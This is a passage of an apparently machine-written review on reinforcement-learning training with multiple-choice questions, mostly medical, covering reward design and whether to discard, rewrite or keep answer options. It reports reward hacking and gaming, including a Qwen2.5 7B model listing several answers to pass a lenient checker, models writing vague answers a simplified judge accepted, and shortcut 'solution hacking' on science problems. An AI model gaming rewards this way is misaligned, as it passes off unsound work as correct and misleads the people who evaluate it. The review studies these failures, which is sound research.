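Larger models can have the same problem. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) built a 32-billion-parameter medical model from Qwen3 32B. They fine-tuned it on 107,033 synthetic examples of clinical reasoning and 32,682 worked questions from another dataset, then ran GRPO on about 32,000 multiple-choice questions. The reward combined a check of the answer letter with terms for layout, length and repetition. It favoured shorter responses when the answer was correct and longer ones when it was wrong, since a model that is failing a question may need to think more.

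Adly's team report that complex medical questions often had guessable answers, and that the model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. They don't count how often this happened in their own traces, and the percentages they quote come from other studies. The developers observed this first-hand, and one of them is a doctor who checked the answers, but their account doesn't show whether training made flawed reasoning more or less common.

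They partly blame GRPO, which they say cannot evaluate how a model reached its answer. But the limitation is in the reward, because GRPO can use any score, including one from a judge that reads each step.

An earlier version of their training also shows that short traces can be bad. A penalty on very long answers reduced the average length from about 1,428 tokens to 245, before the average rose again to 465. Some of the resulting answers were poorly written and appeared to contain invented facts.

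### Shortcuts on hard science problems

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) is the most careful audit of correct answers, and covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. It defines "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test, such as a numerical search, a guessed formula or a remembered answer that the model checks against only one of the given facts. A method that differs from the official solution doesn't count as solution hacking if experts would accept it.

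One problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck working out the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. It received full marks without deriving the shape.

Ren's team had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions as shortcuts or sound without seeing the automatic verdicts. One expert labeled each solution. The team chose the sample to contain many suspicious cases, and the experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of it. The team used these labels to tune instructions for three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so the other two had to agree on those.

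The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. The table gives its results, in per cent, for 3,528 solutions to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Correct answers | Shortcuts among all answers | Shortcuts among correct answers | Correct without a shortcut |
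|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
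| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Weaker models generally took more shortcuts. GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers but ranked third when only answers without a shortcut counted. The panel flagged solutions to harder problems more often, at 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam.

Ren's team call these rates lower bounds because, in the sample that experts checked, the panel missed shortcuts more often than it raised false alarms. The rates may not be lower bounds for the weakest models. Experts rejected about a third of the panel's flags in the sample. If they also rejected a third of the flags on GPT-4.1, false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts for that model.

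The definition is also debatable, as one of the team's own examples shows. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. This counts as a shortcut under the panel's standard, but many mathematicians would accept it because a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is correct.

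A further experiment suggests that most of the flagged answers did not reflect an ability to solve the problem. Ren's team told three models that only a rigorous derivation would count and that they could decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the share of answers flagged as shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly declined to answer where they had previously used a shortcut. On some sets of competition problems, however, correct answers without a shortcut became more common, so the models could sometimes do the derivation when the instructions required it.

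Ren's team conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing and checking better than giving up. They say they are not claiming a causal link, and they ran no training experiment. Their comparison of successive model versions gives the idea only weak support. Newer versions have probably had more reinforcement learning, so a simple version of the conjecture would predict a rise in shortcuts in all three model families. Instead, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8.

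### When answering first is legitimate

Ren's team exclude subjects that depend on recall from their audit, and they treat eliminating listed options as legitimate. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of answers to general knowledge questions, because remembering the answer is the intended method there. Many medical exam questions are closer to these than to a physics derivation. A doctor who reads about itchy, watery eyes may legitimately think of ketotifen at once and give the reasons afterwards.

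Measurements inside models partly support this reading. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU questions, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final letter much better than chance before the written reasoning began. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the answer became predictable much more gradually. One would expect this if the model recalls the answers to factual questions and has to work out the harder ones.

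*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find early predictability in a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the model was smaller and the probe read only 64 tokens at a time instead of everything written so far. But the earlier result may not apply to the small models used in most of the medical training experiments.

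Accuracy results also suggest that models rely heavily on recall. Xu's team found that asking for written reasoning did not raise scores on four medical benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the model Adly's team trained gained 2.3 points on the medical part of MMLU-Pro but lost 0.4 on MedMCQA, whose questions are mostly short and factual. The team attributes the loss to training that favours long explanations over quick recall, but the loss is small enough to be chance, and their length reward favoured short correct answers.

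Short traces are not a reliable sign of bad reasoning. Schumann and Riezler found that, among correct answers to the same mathematics question, the longest trace was by far the least likely to be sound. Their reinforcement learning runs also raised process accuracy, with or without solvability weighting, though on mathematics and photographs rather than medicine.

These findings make it unlikely that answering first is always a shortcut, but they don't show that it was harmless in Zhang's experiment. A model that recalls the right drug and a model that recognises the list of options would write the same opening sentence. A contrast set could distinguish the two models, but no published medical training run appears to have included such a test both before and after the model began to answer first.

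## Keeping, rewriting or discarding multiple-choice questions

Many of these shortcuts depend on the options, so some developers discard multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as free-response questions before training. Others keep the options and accept some spurious rewards.

### Discarding questions that a model can guess

The AI company Reflection AI has one of the strictest policies. For reinforcement learning on its open-weight model Beam, it collected over a million mathematics and science questions and removed those a model could guess. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these included multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix, and questions with very common answers, such as 0, 1 or π. The company also removed questions that a model can answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula.

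Reflection AI argues that guessable questions teach a model to guess in its reasoning trace instead of deriving the answer. It says the traces then stop getting longer during training, and the model "degenerates to a guess-based policy". This resembles what Zhang and colleagues saw when their small medical model began to answer first. Reflection AI reports no comparison of training with and without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

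The policy also suits some subjects better than others. The final question pool is 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology. In medicine, a rule against memorised facts would remove many legitimate questions, because exams often test recall of the right drug.

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) removed multiple-choice questions from the mathematics problems they collected for *Big-Math*. They argue that reinforcement learning should teach a model to reason correctly, and that a model guessing among options is right 25% to 50% of the time without doing so. About 117,000 of the 643,374 problems they assembled from public collections were multiple-choice, mostly from Chinese school exams. They also removed true-or-false and yes-or-no questions, and about 204,000 problems remained after all their filters.

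Guo and colleagues list two more models whose developers avoided multiple-choice questions, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking v1.5. They report that these developers either discarded the questions or rewrote them, but don't specify which developer did which. For Seed-Thinking, they cite the report on a different model, Seed1.5-VL, so their account is weak evidence of how Seed-Thinking's developers handled these questions.

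### Rewriting questions and keeping them

Albalak and colleagues did not want to lose all 117,000 questions, so they also tried to rewrite them. Llama 3.1 405B did the work in four steps:

1. It extracted the key facts and planned the form of the new answer.
2. It rewrote the problem without options.
3. It judged whether the new version had lost, changed or added information, and whether it made sense alone.
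4. It checked that every earlier step had produced what it should.

This left 88,983 questions. The team then had a small and a large Llama model attempt each one several times. They kept a question only if at least one model solved it at least once and the small model did not solve it every time. When neither model could solve a question, the team could not tell whether the question was hard or the rewritten answer was wrong. About 40,000 questions failed this test, more than failed the rewriting. The final set has 47,010 questions, about 40% of the original.

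According to Guo and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CrossThink leaves out multiple-choice questions that depend on their options and rewrites the rest as short-answer questions.

AlphaMed, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning on 19,778 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. The questions kept their answer options, and the model was rewarded for choosing the correct one.

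### Questions that need their options

Some questions have no single answer once the options are gone. Guo and colleagues wrote a filter that rejects four kinds:

- questions with phrases such as "which of the following", "EXCEPT" or "NOT true"
- questions that ask for the "best" description or explanation
- questions whose answer depends entirely on the choices given
- questions whose options contain figures or tables

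"Which of the following is a fruit?" fails because too many answers would be correct. "What is the most likely diagnosis?" passes.

Two studies show how many medical questions such filters remove. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to convert exam questions, including AlphaMed's training set. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) used GPT-4.1.

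| Questions | Converted by | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed training set | Taveekitworachai and colleagues | 19,778 | 14,382 | 27% |
| MedQA | Taveekitworachai and colleagues | 1,273 | 1,233 | 3% |
| MedQA | Cocchieri and colleagues | 1,273 | 1,259 | 1% |
| MedMCQA | Taveekitworachai and colleagues | 6,150 | 2,180 | 65% |
| MedMCQA | Cocchieri and colleagues | 4,183 | about 3,000 | about 28% |
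| MedXpertQA | Taveekitworachai and colleagues | 2,450 | 2,086 | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | Taveekitworachai and colleagues | 818 | 736 | 10% |
| MMLU (six medical subjects) | Cocchieri and colleagues | 1,089 | 895 | 18% |

Nearly all of MedQA is kept because its questions, which average 118 words, describe a patient in enough detail that the description usually narrows down the answer. MedMCQA questions average 14 words. The two teams used different parts of MedMCQA, but the gap between 65% and 28% suggests that the decision to keep a question also depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

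A question that passes the filter may still have several good answers. The rewritten question about the pregnant patient with a bladder infection would ask for the best treatment, with nitrofurantoin as the key. Doctors also prescribe cephalexin and fosfomycin in such cases, but neither was among the original options, so the exam's writers never had to rank them against nitrofurantoin. A model that answered with either would get no reward.

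The problem is worse in law. The Law School Admission Test often asks which of five statements, if true, would most weaken an argument. Without the statements, such a question has unlimited correct answers. The Ukrainian question about what a child under 14 may do independently would probably also have several correct answers without its options.

### Rewriting compared with ordinary training

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of removing the options from the MedQA training questions:

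- **Stripped:** they deleted the options from every question, including those that need them.
- **Filtered:** they first removed questions that failed the filter, then deleted the options from the rest.
- **Rewritten:** a language model turned each question into a short-answer or fill-in-the-blank question and kept the patient's details unchanged.

The table compares these with ordinary reinforcement learning on the lettered originals. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

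| Test set | Qwen2-7B: ordinary | Stripped | Filtered | Rewritten | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary | Stripped | Filtered | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.25 | 48.70 | 48.00 | 48.39 | 62.14 | 65.20 | 65.04 | 64.41 |
| SuperGPQA (clinical) | 25.53 | 26.11 | 26.60 | 26.27 | 33.58 | 35.39 | 35.39 | 35.39 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 46.21 | 47.07 | 46.09 | 45.72 | 57.46 | 57.95 | 59.17 | 58.19 |
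| MedXpertQA | 10.98 | 10.29 | 10.86 | 10.24 | 16.29 | 15.47 | 16.45 | 15.67 |
| PubMedQA | 72.50 | 72.00 | 72.90 | 71.20 | 77.80 | 78.30 | 78.50 | 78.80 |
| Average | 40.89 | 40.83 | 40.89 | 40.36 | 49.45 | 50.46 | 50.91 | 50.49 |

Removing the options from the training questions made almost no difference for Qwen and raised Llama's average by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Llama's largest gain, 2.3 to 3.1 points, was on MedQA, a multiple-choice exam. So training on free answers did not lower the models' scores on multiple-choice tests, even though they had not trained in that format.

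The differences are small and the paper reports only one run of each method, so they don't establish that rewriting is better for Llama. The three Llama scores on SuperGPQA are identical, which is odd for separate training runs and may be a copying error. Training with curated distractors, which keeps the options but makes the wrong ones more tempting, beat all three methods on average, by 1.7 to 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.0 to 1.4 for Llama.

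Guo's team argue that PubMedQA favours the models trained without options, because it asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" instead of a letter. That advantage doesn't explain Llama's result, because Llama still gains 1.0 to 1.6 points when PubMedQA is excluded. PubMedQA is also a poor test of free answers. Cocchieri and colleagues excluded it from their benchmark because yes-or-no answers don't fit an open question, and Reflection AI would have discarded it as guessable. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a model can produce a diagnosis or a drug name without options, which is what rewriting should teach.

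Removing the options from every question worked about as well as filtering first, which is surprising because many questions have no clear answer without their options. The likely reason is that a model almost never matches the key on such a question, and a group of samples that are all wrong has no effect on training, so these questions waste compute but do little harm.

### Training in one format and answering in another

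Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained several models with reinforcement learning, either on AlphaMed's multiple-choice questions or on versions converted to take free answers. They then tested each model in both formats on four medical exams, with a language model marking the free answers.

In the table's column headings, "letters" and "free" refer to the training format. The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The free-answer tests contain only convertible questions, so the first three columns are not comparable with the last three.

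| Starting model | Lettered test: before | After letters | After free | Free-answer test: before | After letters | After free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.6 | 31.3 | 32.6 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 25.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 27.6 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| m1 7B | 39.3 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
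| AlphaMed 7B | 40.5 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 38.4 |

(Qwen2.5 7B started with a score below chance on the lettered test, probably because it often gave its answer in the wrong form. It scored 31.2% when the prompt asked it to reason first.)

The training format made little difference on the lettered test. The two versions of each model scored within 2.6 points of each other, which agrees with the results of Guo's team.

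Letter training improved five of the six models on the free-answer test. This is good evidence that models learn more from lettered questions than how to choose letters. Free-answer training helped m1 and AlphaMed more than letter training did, and it helped OpenThinker3 almost as much as letter training did. It lowered Qwen3's score by about two points and sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5 models.

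The harm to Qwen2.5 7B came from a new form of reward hacking. Removing the options had stopped the model from guessing a letter, but the reward check was careless. The check gave 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the final answer, so the model learned to list several answers, which the judge in the final test penalised.

AlphaMed is the clearest example of the opposite problem. It scored 40.5% on multiple-choice questions but only 9.5% on free-answer questions, where its base model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 43.2%. Asking AlphaMed to reason first raised its free-answer score to 24.5%, and further training on free answers raised that score to 38.4% without lowering its multiple-choice score. AlphaMed therefore probably kept much of its medical knowledge but had trouble expressing it without options.

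Letter training doesn't always have this effect. Taveekitworachai's team trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same lettered questions as AlphaMed, and it reached 46.3% on free answers. They suggest that AlphaMed's longer training or different rewards might explain the gap, but performance changed little when they doubled their own model's training time or removed its reward for correct layout. The cause of AlphaMed's low score is still unclear.

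The team also mixed lettered questions with questions that asked for a ranked list of possible answers, and gave a larger reward when the correct answer came earlier. Qwen2.5 7B then scored 40.0% on letters and 47.9% on free answers, slightly better than after training on lettered questions alone. Mixing lettered questions with questions that asked for a single free answer worked much worse, with scores of 12.8% on letters and 32.0% on free answers.

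### Consistency across formats

ReMedQA tests whether finished models give the same answer to a question in different formats. Cocchieri and colleagues prepared seven versions of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU:

1. the original four options
2. the correct option always in position D
3. options without letters
4. options with Roman numerals
5. an instruction to select the three wrong options
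6. the correct option replaced with "None of the provided options"
7. no options at all

They report two strict scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which all seven answers agree, even if they are wrong. The table shows results in per cent for five of the 11 models they tested.

| Model | Average accuracy over seven versions | ReAcc | ReCon |
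|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

A model's ReAcc can never exceed its accuracy on its worst version. For the large models, that was the version with "None of the provided options", on which GPT-5 mini scored about 64%. Its ReAcc of 58% is close to that limit, so it was fairly consistent on the other six versions. Clinicians who reviewed a similar substitution found that a third of the altered questions no longer had a clear answer, so part of the apparent unreliability probably comes from the altered questions.

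The difference between lettered and free answers was much smaller. GPT-5 mini scored 90.6% on the original questions and 85.8% without options, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B lost about four points. The medical models in the team's main comparison, which were smaller at 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, did better without options. Llama3-Med42-8B, for example, rose from 65.4% to 72.0%. Cocchieri's team conclude that distractors confuse small models while large ones benefit from the options.

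The marking method may explain part of the small models' gain. A judge matched each free answer to one of the original options, so a vague answer could earn a mark if it was closer to the correct option than to the others. ReMedQA also can't show what training on answer letters did to these models, because it tests only finished models, which their developers trained in many ways.

### What each choice costs

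Keeping the options makes the reward less accurate. Guo's team found spurious rewards in 26% of the MedQA responses they checked before improving the distractors. The options also contain cues to the answer. Cocchieri and colleagues gave models the MedQA options without the questions. GPT-5 mini scored 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Solvability weighting can reduce the reward for lucky guesses but does not remove these cues.

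Discarding multiple-choice questions avoids both problems but leaves fewer questions to train on. This works in mathematics, where Albalak's team still had 204,000 problems. Most of the medical training data in these studies comes from multiple-choice exams, so discarding those questions would leave very little.

Rewriting multiple-choice questions as free-answer questions discards those that need their options and removes the distractors from the rest. Distractors often carry expert knowledge of common mistakes, and without them a model is penalised only for the errors it makes by itself. Free answers are also hard to mark reliably. After Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer with option letters, it scored 46.3% on free answers when a language model marked them, but 10.0% when they had to match the key exactly. Exact matching rejected almost four in five answers that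 the language model accepted.

A free-answer reward can be less informative than a multiple-choice reward if the checker rejects many correct answers. Learning speed depends on J, the rate of accepting good answers minus the rate of accepting bad ones. J is 0.75 for blind guessing among four options and about 0.2 for an exact match that accepts a fifth of correct answers and no wrong ones. Training checks are usually more lenient, but a lenient check let Qwen2.5 7B earn rewards by listing several answers.

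A language model can mark answers more accurately, but its instructions matter. When Taveekitworachai's team simplified the instructions for the language-model judge that scored ranked lists of answers, the model being trained learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. The trained model's score on the final test fell from 48.7 to 26.2, on a scale where 100 means the correct answer always comes first.

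Strong judges with careful instructions do better. In ReMedQA, human annotators agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the matches between free answers and options. A second model decided whether answers that matched no option were correct, and a medical expert judged 81% of its decisions fully right and 7% partly right. Such answers made up at most 10% of each dataset, so these mistakes affected only one or two answers in a hundred. But training on MedQA with eight samples per question would need about 81,000 judgments per pass through the data.

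Reflection AI found that judges marking science questions were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the key was 3.5 m/s. Two correct calculations can also differ because one uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity and the other 9.81. The team rewrote questions to state the units, precision and constants, and usually limited answers to 200 characters to stop models from hedging. They also dropped questions on which the judge gave different marks to the same answer. These steps are easier for a physical quantity than for a treatment plan or a legal argument.

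The training evidence for these trade-offs comes from small models. Guo's team compared rewriting with ordinary training on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Taveekitworachai's team compared formats on models with 3 to 7 billion. ReMedQA includes models with up to 120 billion parameters but involves no training. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Its developers discarded guessable questions and did not publish a comparison with keeping or rewriting them. No published experiment appears to compare the three policies on a model of Beam's size.
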